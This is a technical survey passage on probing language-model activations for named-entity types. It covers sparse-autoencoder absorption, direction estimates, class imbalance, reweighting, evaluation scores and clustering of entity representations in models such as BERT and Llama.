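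Absorption occurred in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it. No single latent tested matched the F1 of a linear probe. These experiments used first letters, which have unambiguous labels, but the argument applies to any hierarchy. For example, a "person" latent could be inactive on exactly the athletes for whom the dictionary has a more specific latent.

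Absorption also makes angles harder to interpret. The decoder vector of an absorbing "athlete" latent is "person" plus a refinement, which is what Park and colleagues expect a child's vector to look like. Its cosine with the "person" direction therefore cannot show whether the dictionary still has a reliable "person" latent. Testing this requires checking which persons fail to activate the "person" latent.

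Chanin and colleagues look for feature splitting by training probes on a few latents at a time. If two latents predict a label much better than the best single latent, the dictionary has probably split the feature. For entity types, one could start with the latent that best predicts "person", add others, and record which fine types each one contributes.

### Checking a direction

The simplest check is the cosine between a parent direction and the vector from parent to child, but its value depends on how both are computed. With a softmax probe, one first subtracts the average weight row from each row, because the data determine only the differences between rows. Rescaling the activations also changes the cosine, so a paper should state whether and how the activations were whitened.

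The samples matter too. If the same mentions supply both the parent's mean and the child's, nested sets push the cosine towards zero. If separate mentions do, noise pushes it below zero. One remedy is to divide the mentions into three separate sets, estimate the child's mean c from one and the parent's mean twice, as p₁ and p₂, from the others, and compute

(c − p₁) · p₂

Sampling noise cancels out of this product on average. All means should be measured from a fixed origin, such as the mean of all mentions. The result should be compared with the same calculation for random parents with the same number of children, a control similar to the one Malashin and colleagues used for image classes.

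Even a reliable cosine may depend on how common each child type is in the corpus. In the toy case, the cosine between the difference of means and the step from "person" to "athlete" is 0 when the two kinds of person are equally common and about 0.2 when 90% are athletes. Retraining the coarse probe with different shares of each child type, say 10%, 50% and 90% athletes, and the same total number of persons would show how much the direction depends on the shares. Repeated samples with equal shares show how much it varies from sampling noise alone. If the direction varies much more when the shares change, a paper should report the shares along with the direction, or weight the mentions so that each child type counts equally.

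With more than two types, comparing whole spaces is more informative than comparing single rows. Both Sakata and colleagues and Nava and Wyart use a measure of this kind. Let U hold k perpendicular unit vectors that span the coarse contrasts, and let V do the same for the fine ones. The overlap is

(1/k) · ‖UᵀV‖²

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is 1 if the coarse space lies entirely inside the fine one. For the OntoNotes conversion, U has three vectors and V has ten. On an activation of 2,048 numbers, two random spaces of those sizes would overlap by about 10/2,048, or 0.005. A value well below 1 would mean that the coarse probe relies on something the fine probe does not, or that one of them has not trained properly.

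These measurements can't show whether the model uses the direction; testing that requires changing the activations and looking at the output. For example, in a text that ends "Serena Williams is a", one could add the direction from "person" to "location" to the activation at the last token of the name. If the model uses the direction, continuations that fit a place should become more likely, while the relative probabilities of "tennis player" and "politician" should hardly change. The minimum control is a random direction of the same length, and the same test should be run on the "person" directions from both the coarse and the fine probe. If those two directions differ in angle but have the same effect on the output, the difference probably reflects the labels and the corpus more than anything the model uses.

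## Rare types, dominant types and the non-entity majority

Most words in a text are not part of any entity, and most entities fall into a few types. Within a coarse type, one or two finer types often account for most mentions. Correcting one of these imbalances can leave the others unchanged.

### Where the imbalance lies

The largest imbalance is between O, the non-entity label, and all the entity labels combined. In *Majority or Minority*, Nemoto, Kitada and Iyatomi (2024) report that 82.17% of tokens in CoNLL-2003 and 88.34% in OntoNotes are labelled O. A token probe that outputs O for every word would therefore be about 82% accurate on CoNLL-2003 and 88% accurate on OntoNotes. CoNLL-2003 has a higher share of entity tokens than most corpora; *Named Entity Recognition with Partially Annotated Training Data* (2019) puts the usual share at about 9%, give or take five percentage points.

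The gap disappears for a span probe that is given the entity boundaries. A probe that has to find the boundaries has a much harder task, because a 14-word sentence, about the average length in CoNLL, has 105 possible spans and contains only one or two names. Morand and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on true mentions by the ratio of negatives to positives in each batch.

CoNLL's largest entity type has about twice as many training mentions as its smallest, while OntoNotes-18 has about 46 organisation mentions for every law mention. The ranking of types can depend on whether mentions or tokens are counted. Locations are CoNLL's largest type by mentions, with 30%, but *Focusing on Potential Named Entities During Active Label Acquisition* (2021) ranks persons first with 33% and locations third with 24%. It probably counts tokens, which would favour persons because people's names tend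 to be longer than place names.

The mix of subtypes within a coarse type changes the coarse type's direction, as in the example of athletes and politicians, and also hides errors. When OntoNotes is converted to CoNLL's types, laws probably make up less than 5% of MISC, so a probe could miss every law and still find 95% of the class.

### The effective number of types

An inventory's length is a poor guide to how varied its labels are. A better one is the effective number of types,

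N = exp(−Σ_t p_t · log p_t)

where p_t is the share of mentions that have type t. If K types are equally common, N equals K. If one type has nearly all the mentions, N is close to 1. CoNLL's training mentions are 30.4% locations, 28.1% persons, 26.9% organisations and 14.6% miscellaneous names, which gives an entropy of 1.353 and an effective number of about 3.9, close to the maximum of four.

Michael and colleagues call this quantity diversity and report 9.71 for the OntoNotes entity spans they used, out of 18 types. The predictions of an ordinary supervised probe on BERT-large had a diversity of 8.58, which suggests that the probe predicted the rare types less often than they occur.

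Adding a class can lower the number. With O included, CoNLL's tokens have five classes but an effective number of only about 2.0.

Very rare types also have little effect on the measure. Merging OntoNotes' laws with its works of art would remove one type but lower N only from 9.7 to about 9.6. A high effective number therefore does not guarantee that each type has enough examples.

Choi and colleagues also measured concentration by counting how many types it takes to cover 80% of the labels. When a mention had several types, they divided its weight equally among them.

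| Dataset | Types in the inventory | Types that cover 80% |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes-89 | 89 | 4 |
| FIGER | 112 | 7 |
| UFET | 10,331 | 429 |

More than half of the OntoNotes-89 mentions are "other". The four types that cover 80% are probably its four top-level types. By Gillick and colleagues' totals, roughly 6,700 of the 12,017 mentions have no label below the top level, and dividing the weights as Choi and colleagues do would give the top level a little under 80%. The concentration is therefore partly due to annotators stopping at a coarse label. A probe trained on this data can score well overall without learning much beyond four coarse types.

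UFET has the opposite problem. Its 50 most common types cover less than half of the labels, and the roughly 2,300 ultra-fine types that occur at all average about ten mentions each.

### What scarcity does to a direction

Suppose a researcher estimates the direction for a type by averaging the activations of its n mentions, measured from the mean of all mentions. Let m be the length of the true average, and let individual activations scatter around it with variance s² in each of d dimensions. Averaging reduces the variance to s²/n per dimension, but the noise accumulates over all d dimensions, so its expected squared length is d·s²/n. Almost all of it is at right angles to the true direction. The cosine between the estimated and the true direction is therefore about

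1 / √(1 + d·s² / (n·m²))

The table uses d = 4,096, as in Llama 3.1 8B, with s = 1 and m = 10. Its last column gives the error rate when the estimated direction separates the type from an equally common group centred on the overall mean, with the threshold halfway between them.

| Mentions | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 1.3% |
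| 20 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0.91 | 0.83 | under 0.001% |
| 2,000 | 0.99 | 0.98 | under 0.001% |

A vector estimated from 20 mentions is mostly noise, and a second sample of 20 would give a very different one. Such a vector still classifies almost perfectly, because the two groups lie 5.7 standard deviations apart along it. So a good score on a rare type is weak evidence that the probe has found the right direction, and adding the vector to a model's activations would add mostly noise.

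Directions for finer types are harder to estimate because these types have fewer mentions and usually lie closer to their siblings. If a type with 2,000 mentions and a cosine of 0.99 is divided into ten equal children, and each child's mean lies 5 from its parent's mean instead of 10, the cosine for each child's direction is only 0.74. Halving the distance has the same effect on the cosine as discarding three quarters of the mentions.

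Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so d·s² has to be replaced by the total variance over all dimensions, and the formula is less accurate. The formula also assumes that mentions are independent. OntoNotes has about 300 training mentions of languages, but many of them must repeat the same few names, so the effective n is smaller.

Comparing the directions estimated from two random halves of the type's mentions is a simple way to check the full estimate without knowing s or m. If the cosine between the two directions is r, then under the same assumptions, the estimate from all the mentions has a cosine of about √(2r / (1 + r)) with the true direction. For example, if r is 0.5, the cosine for the full estimate should be about 0.82. Putting all mentions of a name in the same half keeps repeated names from inflating r.

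### When reweighting turns the direction

The usual responses to imbalance are to give rare labels more weight in the loss or to discard some of the common ones. Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, set out when this is harmless. Suppose the true log-odds that a token is an entity are f(h), and a researcher keeps a share a₁ of the entity tokens and a₀ of the O tokens. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds in the reduced data are

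f(h) + log(a₁ / a₀)

Keeping every entity token but only one O token in ten adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the log-odds f(h) that a token is an entity, whatever the value of h. If f is linear, f(h) = w·h + b, this changes only the constant b and leaves the direction w the same. Subtracting 2.3 from b after training restores the original probabilities. Weights in the loss work the same way, and in a softmax probe each type's constant shifts by the logarithm of its weight.

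This holds only if the true log-odds are linear and the data are ample. In Fithian and Hastie's hypothetical counterexample, eating oatmeal raises the log-odds of a rare disease from −4 to −1 among people with a family history of it, and lowers them from −5 to −10 among everyone else. A linear model without an interaction has to give oatmeal one coefficient for both groups. On the full population that coefficient is 1.4, because nearly all the cases that oatmeal affects are in the family-history group. With equal numbers of sick and healthy people, it is −0.83. Equalising the classes reverses the sign because it raises the probability of disease in the other group from near zero to a level that influences the fit.

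A coarse entity type can create the same conditions. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) simulates a species with two subspecies that respond to one variable with coefficients of 1.5 and −2. The model fits each subspecies but not the species as a whole, whose estimated coefficient depends heavily on how many background points the researcher includes. "Person", which covers both athletes and politicians, is like the species, and O, the non-entity label, is like the background. O is itself a mixture of verbs, punctuation and common nouns such as "player", so there is little reason to expect exactly linear log-odds.

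The turn may be small. In the earlier toy case with 90% athletes, reducing persons from half of the data to a tenth moves the Fisher direction from about 10° to 11°. It is easy to measure the turn on real activations by training with and without the weights and comparing the rows.

#### Penalties and small samples

Most probes penalise the length of the weight vector w, which can change its direction even when the log-odds are linear. The penalised version of Fisher's direction is (S + λI)⁻¹δ, where δ is the difference between the class means, S is the covariance within the classes and λ is the strength of the penalty. For example, if δ = (1, 0.5) and the variances are 1 and 0.1, the direction without a penalty is (1, 5), which is 79° from the first axis. The angle falls to 70° with λ = 0.1 and 42° with λ = 1. Multiplying every weight in the loss by ten has the same effect as dividing λ by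 ten, so class weights that raise the total loss also weaken the penalty. Rescaling the class weights to average one over the training examples removes this effect.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear boundary can nearly always separate the classes perfectly. The unpenalised loss then has no minimum, because lengthening the weight vector w always lowers it. The direction of w depends on the penalty and on when training stops.

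#### Should entities get more weight?

Results from Nemoto and colleagues are a reason not to assume so. They fine-tuned taggers instead of training probes, and added an extra loss on O tokens to the ordinary one:

λ · (loss on all tokens) + (1 − λ) · (loss on O tokens)

Here λ sets the balance between the two losses. With cross-entropy, O tokens get a weight of 1 and entity tokens a weight of λ. For BERT, they selected a λ of 0.175 on CoNLL and 0.125 on OntoNotes, so each O token counted about six to eight times as much as each entity token. This weighting had the best macro F1 on all four of their datasets, ahead of weights based on inverse class frequency. The gain may not carry over to frozen activations, but the result shows that inverse-frequency weights need testing like any other setting.

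Nemoto and colleagues also point out that dropping or repeating whole sentences does little to reduce the O majority, since every sentence brings its own O tokens. With a probe, however, a researcher can drop individual O tokens from the stored activations after the model has processed the full sentence, without changing the context of the remaining tokens.

### Choosing a score

Different scores can rank the same two probes in opposite orders. In an example with invented counts, 8,800 of 10,000 tokens are labelled O (non-entity), and every error confuses an entity with O.

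| Type | Tokens | Probe A: correct | Probe A: false alarms | Probe B: correct | Probe B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSON | 800 | 720 | 80 | 704 | 96 |
| ORGANIZATION | 380 | 304 | 76 | 296 | 84 |
| LAW | 20 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

| Score | Always O | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Micro F1, entity types | 0% | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| Macro F1, entity types | 0% | 56.7% | 74.7% |

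Probe A has higher accuracy and micro F1, although it never identifies a law. Macro F1 gives each type equal weight, and probe B scores 18 points higher on it. For this reason, *Uncovering Main Causalities for Long-tailed Information Extraction* (2021) focuses on macro F1 and mean recall, on OntoNotes among other datasets. It also groups types by their number of training examples (many, medium or few) and reports results for each group. Description-length scores sum the loss over examples, so common types dominate them too.

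Macro F1 has the opposite weakness, since a single example of a rare type can change it noticeably. If probe B correctly identified one more law entity, its macro F1 would rise by almost a full point, whereas one more person entity would hardly change it. Papers should state whether O is among the classes. When each token has one label, micro F1 over all classes, including O, equals accuracy.

These scores all depend on where the probe draws the line between "law" and "not law". The area under the precision-recall curve does not, because it uses only the order in which the probe ranks the tokens. Suppose probe B's ten highest-scoring tokens for LAW include 8 laws, its top 28 include 14, its top 100 include 18 and its top 1,000 all 20. Multiplying the precision at each point by the gain in recall since the previous one gives

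0.80 · 0.4 + 0.50 · 0.3 + 0.18 · 0.2 + 0.02 · 0.1 ≈ 0.51

A random ranking would have an area of 0.002, the share of laws among the tokens. If probe A ranks the tokens in the same order, its area is also 0.51, so its failure comes from a constant that is too low. Raising the constant would fix the probe without changing its direction. A low area would have indicated a problem with the ranking.

The more familiar area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen law scores higher than a randomly chosen token that is not a law. It is 0.99 for the same ranking, because the 80 or so false alarms in the top 100 are a tiny fraction of the 9,980 tokens that are not laws. This figure is correct but would mislead anyone who wants a list of laws.

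The precision-recall area depends on how common the type is. It would rise from 0.51 to about 0.82 if nine in ten of the tokens that are not of that type were removed from the test set, while the ROC area would stay the same. A test set should therefore keep the natural frequencies even when the training set does not, or the paper should report the share of positives next to the score.

### Imbalance in published results

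The clearest recent example comes from probes for an entity's state instead of its type. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of people putting objects into seven boxes, removing them and moving them between boxes. They trained 100 yes/no probes, one per object, to detect whether the object was in a given box. One set of probes read the activation at the box's number in each operation, where a model that tracks the contents step by step should represent what is currently in the box. Another set read the activation at the last word of the final question.

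| Model and position | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B, each operation | 88% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, each operation | 85% | 51% | 15% |
| CodeLlama-13B, final question | 89% | 63% | 57% |

The accuracy covers only objects that the text mentions, which removes the easiest negatives. Even so, in CodeLlama-13B it differs by only one point between the two positions, while precision differs by 44. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the information only once the question has named a box, whereas accuracy alone would suggest that it keeps track of the boxes as it reads.

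If the three figures for each operation describe the same cases, the object was present in about 4.5% of them. A probe that always answered "absent" would then have been right about 95% of the time, more often than either trained probe. Tang and colleagues weighted the classes by inverse frequency, which makes a probe more likely to answer "present" and may explain part of the low precision.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, varied the class imbalance directly. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B for 113 yes/no tasks, several of which concern entity types, such as whether a person is an athlete or a politician. They raised the share of positives from 5% to 95% in 19 steps, keeping it the same in training and test data. They tested whether probes on sparse autoencoder latents improved on five ordinary methods, using validation data to select the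 method. They selected the autoencoder probes more often when the classes were very unequal, but average test performance did not improve at any ratio, or with very small training sets of 2 to 1,024 examples.

This evidence is useful but limited for rare entity types. Kantamneni and colleagues scored everything by area under the ROC curve, which barely reflects a collapse in precision. Their most extreme ratio, 5%, is also mild compared with OntoNotes, where laws make up 0.3% of training mentions.

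#### Rare types and rare names

Rarity can make a type look absent from a model. When Michael and colleagues let a probe on BERT-large form its own groups, the groups matched DATE with a score of 0.70, but EVENT, LAW and LANGUAGE with scores of 0.03 or less. They suggest that these types need more specialised world knowledge, but rarity could also explain the low scores. The probe's groups had an effective number of 7.5, and languages are about 0.4% of the mentions. Even if every language fell into one group of average size, languages would be under 3% of that group, and the score could not exceed about 0.05. So the result does not establish that BERT fails to distinguish languages. A supervised probe with a few hundred examples would be a fairer test.

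A type can also be hard because its names are rare in the text the model learned from, which can't be seen by counting labels. In *All Entities are Not Created Equal*, Deshmukh, Umadi and colleagues (2024) sorted UFET's test mentions into four groups by the number of Google results for each. These counts had rank correlations above 0.95 with the real frequencies in four large training collections. The best system they tested was Li and colleagues' system that turns types into sentences.

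| Dataset | F1, rarest mentions | F1, most frequent mentions |
|---|---|---|
| UFET | 45.6% | 54.2% |
| OntoNotes-89 | 77.8% | 81.8% |

The gap remained in Qwen3 models of every size that Deshmukh and colleagues tried. Mention length may explain some of it. The rarest UFET mentions average almost 12 tokens, as in "the Baton Rouge police chief and the serial murder task force", while the most frequent average little more than one, as in "the film". Deshmukh and colleagues tested complete typing systems, not probes, but the lesson applies to probes too. If a probe does badly on a rare type, comparing its results on well-known and obscure names within that type helps to show whether the problem lies in the labels or in the model's knowledge.

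### Remedies and their costs

Equal-size subsampling reduces every type to the number of mentions the rarest one has. For OntoNotes-18 this means about 280 each, or 5,040 of the 81,828 training mentions, and discards 94% of the data. Contrasts between types become noisier, because the noise in a contrast between two types is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂. With the values of d, s and m used above, the cosine for organisations against laws falls from 0.93 to 0.88. Between two types with 13,000 mentions each it falls from 0.997 to 0.88, for no benefit. Keeping five common mentions for every rare one is a reasonable compromise, and gives a cosine of 0.92 for organisations against laws. Equal sizes are most useful for checking whether a difference between two types comes only from their counts, ideally with results averaged over several random draws.

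For the O class, Fithian and Hastie offer a better method than random thinning. A rough pilot probe is first trained to give each token a probability p̃ of being an entity. Each token is then kept with probability |y − p̃|, where y is 1 for an entity and 0 for O. A comma with p̃ = 0.001 is kept one time in a thousand, while a capitalised O word with p̃ near 1 is nearly always kept. A new probe is trained on the kept tokens, and the pilot's weights are added to its weights. If the pilot is consistent, the result approaches the full-data direction even when the log-odds are not linear, which ordinary subsampling does not guarantee. When they are linear, the result has twice the variance of a probe trained on every token. But storing the activations of one layer of Llama-3.2-1B for all of OntoNotes takes only about 7 gigabytes at two bytes per number, or somewhat more once words split into several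 tokens, so keeping every O token is often simplest.

A minimum count per type avoids claims about directions that are mostly noise. Turning the cosine formula around gives

n = (d·s² / m²) · c² / (1 − c²)

for a target cosine c. With the same values, 0.90 takes about 175 mentions and 0.95 about 380, so OntoNotes' laws and languages would pass the lower bar and fail the higher one. For a type only half as far from the mean, both numbers quadruple. The cost is that conclusions then cover only common types, which may be the ones that models represent best. The mentions of an excluded type should also drop out of the loss instead of becoming O.

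Merging rare types keeps their mentions but loses the distinction between them. The names of laws and works of art are both titles, so a class that merged them would have something in common, unlike MISC. But 78% of its mentions would be works of art, so the direction a probe learned for it would mostly reflect that type. Researchers should decide on such mergers before seeing the results, because merging whichever types the probe confuses is an easy way to raise its score.

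The only drawback of reporting every type separately is the space it takes, provided that each figure comes with an interval. If a probe finds 28 of the 40 laws in OntoNotes' test data, its recall is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 55% to 82%. Two probes that find 26 and 30 laws are practically indistinguishable.

F1 has no equally simple formula for the margin of error, but resampling can estimate it. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder drew 250 random samples of sentences from each system's output and used the spread of the scores as the margin of error. The winning system scored 88.76% on 5,648 test entities, with a margin of 0.7 points. For rare types it is safer to resample whole documents, because a single article about one treaty may supply a quarter of the law entities.

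## Checking an inventory against the distinctions a model makes without it

A supervised probe is trained to detect the types its labels name, and it usually succeeds. Runge and Hovy (2020), in *Exploring Neural Entity Representations for Semantic Information*, ran the first 512 words of an entity's Wikipedia page through BERT-large, averaged the activations of the last layer, and trained linear probes on 500 entities per type. F1 was 97.9% with 20 types, 94.5% with 33 and 91.5% with 60. This is an easy test, because the opening sentence of a Wikipedia page often states what the entity is. Averaged word2vec vectors, which ignore word order, still reached 81.1% on the 60 types. High scores like these don't show whether BERT itself sorts entities into anything like the 60 types or just holds enough information for a probe to do so.

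When examples are few, a linear probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Testing on new names exposes this, but even a real category can be a minor part of what the activations encode. Suppose two types lie 4 apart on an axis where each has a standard deviation of 1, and an unrelated axis has a standard deviation of 10. A probe trained on the labels gets only 2.3% of mentions wrong. K-means, which forms groups by minimising the distance of points from their group's centre, would split the mentions by their position on the larger axis, so each of its two groups would contain both types in equal parts.

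### Latent subclass learning

Michael and colleagues designed a probe that has to come up with the types itself. The only label it gets is whether a span is an entity. Its formula is

P(entity) = σ(log Σ_i exp(w_i·h))

where σ is the sigmoid and the sum runs over 32 unnamed subclasses. (The boundary is the curved log-sum-exp one described earlier.) If three subclasses have scores of 2, 0 and −3, the exponentials add up to 8.44 and the probability of "entity" is 8.44/9.44, or 89%. The first subclass supplies 88% of the sum, so the mention goes into that group. Two mentions end up in the same group only if that is a convenient way to separate entities from everything else.

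The data were OntoNotes entity spans and about as many random noun phrases that are not entities. The probe computes the vector h by mixing the model's layers, pooling the tokens of the span and applying a small hidden layer, so h is not a raw activation.

#### Why it needs two penalties

Nothing in this formula makes the probe use more than one subclass. Michael and colleagues therefore add two penalties to the loss. If C is a mention's probability distribution over the N = 32 subclasses and H is entropy, the penalties are

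log N − H(average of C) and average of H(C)

The first is small when a batch of mentions is spread evenly across the subclasses, and the second is small when each mention clearly belongs to one subclass. The table gives their results on BERT-large from the run they used to choose settings.

| Training | Agreement with OntoNotes-18 (F1) | Effective number of groups | Subclasses in play per mention | Accuracy on entity or not |
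|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.41 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 96% |
| Equal use only | 0.27 | 4.8 | 31.2 | 96% |
| Clear membership only | 0.23 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 93% |
| Both | 0.48 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 88% |
| Supervised probe with all the labels | 0.87 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 94% |

The F1 here is B-cubed, a score for clusterings. A mention's precision is the fraction of its group that has the same gold type, and its recall is the fraction of mentions with its gold type that are in its group. B-cubed averages both over all mentions. A single group containing every entity scores 0.23.

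Each penalty has a trivial solution when used alone. The penalty on uneven average use is lowest if every mention has a probability of 1/32 for every subclass, but then there are no groups, which is almost exactly what happened in the second row. Putting every mention in the same subclass makes membership perfectly clear, but leaves no distinctions to examine. With equal weights (Michael and colleagues used 1.5 for both), the sum of the penalties is lowest when the subclass carries as much information as possible about the mention.

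Any confident division into 32 equal groups brings both penalties to zero, so the outcome depends on which divisions a small probe can easily compute from the activations. Michael and colleagues kept the hidden layer as small as they could without losing much accuracy, trained five probes, and chose the one whose groups agreed best with those of the other four.

The method also produces groups whether or not they mean anything. On a coreference task, where the gold annotation has only one positive class, it produced between 13 and 16 effective groups for every contextual model. Agreement with external categories makes a group informative.

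### What the probe found in ELMo and BERT

Michael and colleagues' main results are for two models from 2018, BERT-large and ELMo, an older recurrent network. Both agreed with OntoNotes-18 at 0.50, well short of the 0.87 that the supervised probe reached in the earlier run. A lexical baseline scored 0.26, hardly better than a single group. The equal totals conceal quite different groupings:

| OntoNotes type | ELMo | BERT-large |
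|---|---|---|
| PERSON | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| DATE | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| PERCENT | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| ORGANIZATION | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| EVENT | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LAW | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| LANGUAGE | 0.01 | 0.01 |

People form a distinct category in ELMo. Dates form one in BERT, but its groups mix people with countries and nationalities. Michael and colleagues suggest that BERT's tokenizer may be part of the cause, because it splits rare words such as surnames into pieces.

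Numbers are the clearest case where a model's distinctions differ from the inventory's. OntoNotes separates ordinals ("third") from cardinals ("three"), but in both models, small cardinals, up to about seven, fell into groups with the ordinals, while larger ones were separate. A supervised probe would probably learn the OntoNotes distinction easily, and its score would not show that the models separate small cardinals from larger ones.

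Michael and colleagues describe their test as having high specificity and low power. A group that matches a known type is strong evidence that the type is prominent in the activations, because the probe formed the group without labels. A missing type is only weak evidence that the type isn't prominent, because the probe may miss a type that is easy to separate with labels, as it did with the two types on the smaller axis. The penalty for unequal use adds to the disadvantage that rare types already have in such a score, so the near-zero results for events, laws and languages are no reason to drop them from an inventory.

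### Clusters found without any task

Ordinary clustering doesn't even need the entity label. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) took about 210,000 word occurrences from news text and clustered their BERT-base activations into 1,000 groups per layer. The method starts with each occurrence as its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups, which produces a tree. Annotators examined 279 groups from the last layer and found 243 meaningful.

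Several groups were finer than any type in OntoNotes-18, such as the separate groups for the names of baseball players, soccer players and other athletes. Decimal numbers fell into two neighbouring groups, percentages and amounts of money, which match the OntoNotes types PERCENT and MONEY. Other groups reflected distinctions that few annotation projects would choose, such as the region a surname comes from. Of 187 groups that the annotators considered merging with their neighbour in the tree, 142 still made sense after the merger. For example, American rock bands and British rock bands could be merged into rock bands.

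BERT-like models also group together words that OntoNotes labels differently. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) reports a group that contains both "Sweden" and "Swedish", which OntoNotes labels GPE and NORP respectively.

#### Counting matches

To count matches automatically, Dalvi and colleagues say a group matches a tag if at least 90% of its words have that tag. By this rule, 30% of the groups in BERT's last layer matched a part-of-speech tag. The share rose to 50% after they merged the tags into nine coarse ones, and they conclude that BERT has learned the coarser categories. But merging tags can never lower this share, since a group that is at least 90% singular nouns is also at least 90% nouns. A fairer test would compare their merger with random mergers of the tags into nine sets of the same sizes. The same problem would arise in comparing clusters with OntoNotes's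 18 entity types and then with CoNLL's four.

The rule also checks only whether groups are pure, so a type split across a hundred small, pure groups passes as easily as a type contained in a single pure group.

Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, applied the same 90% threshold to seven models of that generation. Between 44% and 72% of groups matched at least one tag in a long list that ranged from suffixes to dictionary categories. Semantic tags, which include some entity types, matched at most 16% of groups. Between 7% and 11% matched capitalisation, but most of those were named entities grouped by meaning, so a group counted as typographic can still contain an entity type.

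#### Larger and newer models

Later clustering studies mostly examine general taxonomies. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) clustered 26 animals by the sparse autoencoder features they activated in Gemma 2 2B. The resulting tree was very accurate for classes, such as mammals and birds, but had notable mistakes among orders and families. The model also made mistakes about the animals' taxonomy, so missing knowledge may explain some of the errors in the tree.

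*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) reports that clustering the activations at the last token of each entity recovered the whole tree of categories in trained checkpoints of Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B. Entities that shared a deeper category were also more similar on average. Both models are small, and a taxonomy of concepts is tidier than the mentions in a news corpus, where one name can have several roles.

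Nava and Wyart found that broad splits account for more of the variation among word vectors than fine ones, so clustering should find broad categories more easily. A coarse inventory therefore has an advantage in any unsupervised check, and a fine type that fails such a check may still be well represented.

### Few-NERD's fine types in Llama and other models

Shachar, Katz and colleagues (2025) tested fine entity types directly in *NER Retriever*, while building a search engine for entities. They took 20 of Few-NERD's fine types, with 20 sentences for each, and compared pairs of mentions by the cosine between their last-token vectors, without any training. The score is the chance that a pair of the same type is more similar than a pair of different types, so random guessing would score 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B, they repeated this for 13 components in each of 32 blocks (layers), 416 in all, and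 averaged the results over five random samples.

| Model | Best place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | value vectors, block 17 | 0.78 |
| T5 11B, encoder | normalised input, block 14 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | key vectors, block 9 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 7B | value vectors, block 6 | 0.56 |

In the attention mechanism, a token's key affects how strongly later tokens attend to it, and its value is what they receive from it.

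Mistral and Gemma may still contain type information despite their low scores. A few dimensions with very large values can dominate a cosine, just as the larger axis dominated k-means in the example above. A supervised probe could ignore those dimensions.

A more serious concern is that a model could score well on this test by distinguishing only Few-NERD's eight coarse types. Each coarse type contains about eight fine types, so if Shachar and colleagues drew their types and pairs at random, only about one in nine pairs of different fine types would share a coarse type, as actor and politician do. The rest would be pairs like politician and mountain, which a coarse distinction is enough to separate.

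Their search results indicate how far the types dominate. For each type, they retrieved as many sentences as there were correct ones and measured the share of retrieved sentences that were correct. Block 17's value vectors scored 0.16 and the final layer scored 0.08. (These figures come from their table; the text gives 0.19 and 0.09.) Adding a small two-layer network trained on 400 types from another dataset raised the score to 0.34. So a good deal of type information was present but did not determine which mentions were most similar, and training on one set of types made others easier to retrieve.

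In a map of the trained vectors, actors lie near politicians and mountains near bodies of water. This is weaker evidence about Llama's own categories, because training had already pulled mentions of the same type together.

### Individual entities as the finest inventory

If one keeps dividing types, from "person" to "politician" to "American president", each type eventually contains a single entity. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested this extreme case on GPT-2, two sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using about 160,000 sentences that mention some 7,800 entities. Identifying an entity from its mention is difficult because names can be ambiguous ("Georgia" is both a country and an American state) and because they vary ("Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same team).

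They measured what fraction of the mentions near an entity's average activation belong to that entity, and what fraction of the entity's own mentions lie near that average. They combined the two into an F1 score and averaged it over levels of difficulty. The best layers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 for ambiguous names and between 0.66 and 0.8 for varying names. In Llama-2 7B, the score for ambiguous names rose from 0.38 at layer 0, before the model had used any context, to 0.87 at layer 8, where the activations for the two Georgias were clearly separated.

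This result depends partly on the entity labels. Sakata and colleagues first reduced the activations to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to choose the dimensions that best separate the entities. The reduction was justified, because random vectors scored almost perfectly on their measure when there were many dimensions. The result shows that a small subspace separates thousands of entities, but leaves open whether identity dominates the full activation.

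If individual entities are easy to separate, a type probe can learn "politician" as a list of politicians. Memorizing those names will then raise its score on a test set that contains them. Splitting the data so that no entity appears in both the training and test sets removes this advantage.

An entity's identity is the finest possible type only when its types are fixed. In UFET, they depend on the sentence. If a model represented every mention of Bill Gates identically, it would score perfectly on identification, but no probe could distinguish the mentions where he is a "philanthropist" from those where he is an "inventor". Sakata and colleagues raise a related doubt about their own measure. They note that an overlap between painters, musicians and novelists may reflect a broader category of artists, so it is not necessarily a failure.

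### Do coarse and fine distinctions peak in different layers?

| Distinction | Model | Where it was clearest |
|---|---|---|
| Entity or not | Llama-3.2-1B | nearly at its best from the first layer |
| Few-NERD fine types | Llama 3.1 8B | block 17 of 32 |
| Few-NERD fine types | Mistral 7B | block 9 of 32 |
| Individual entities | Llama-2 7B | layers 6 to 8 of 32 |
| Exact wording of a name | Pythia and Phi models | middle layers |

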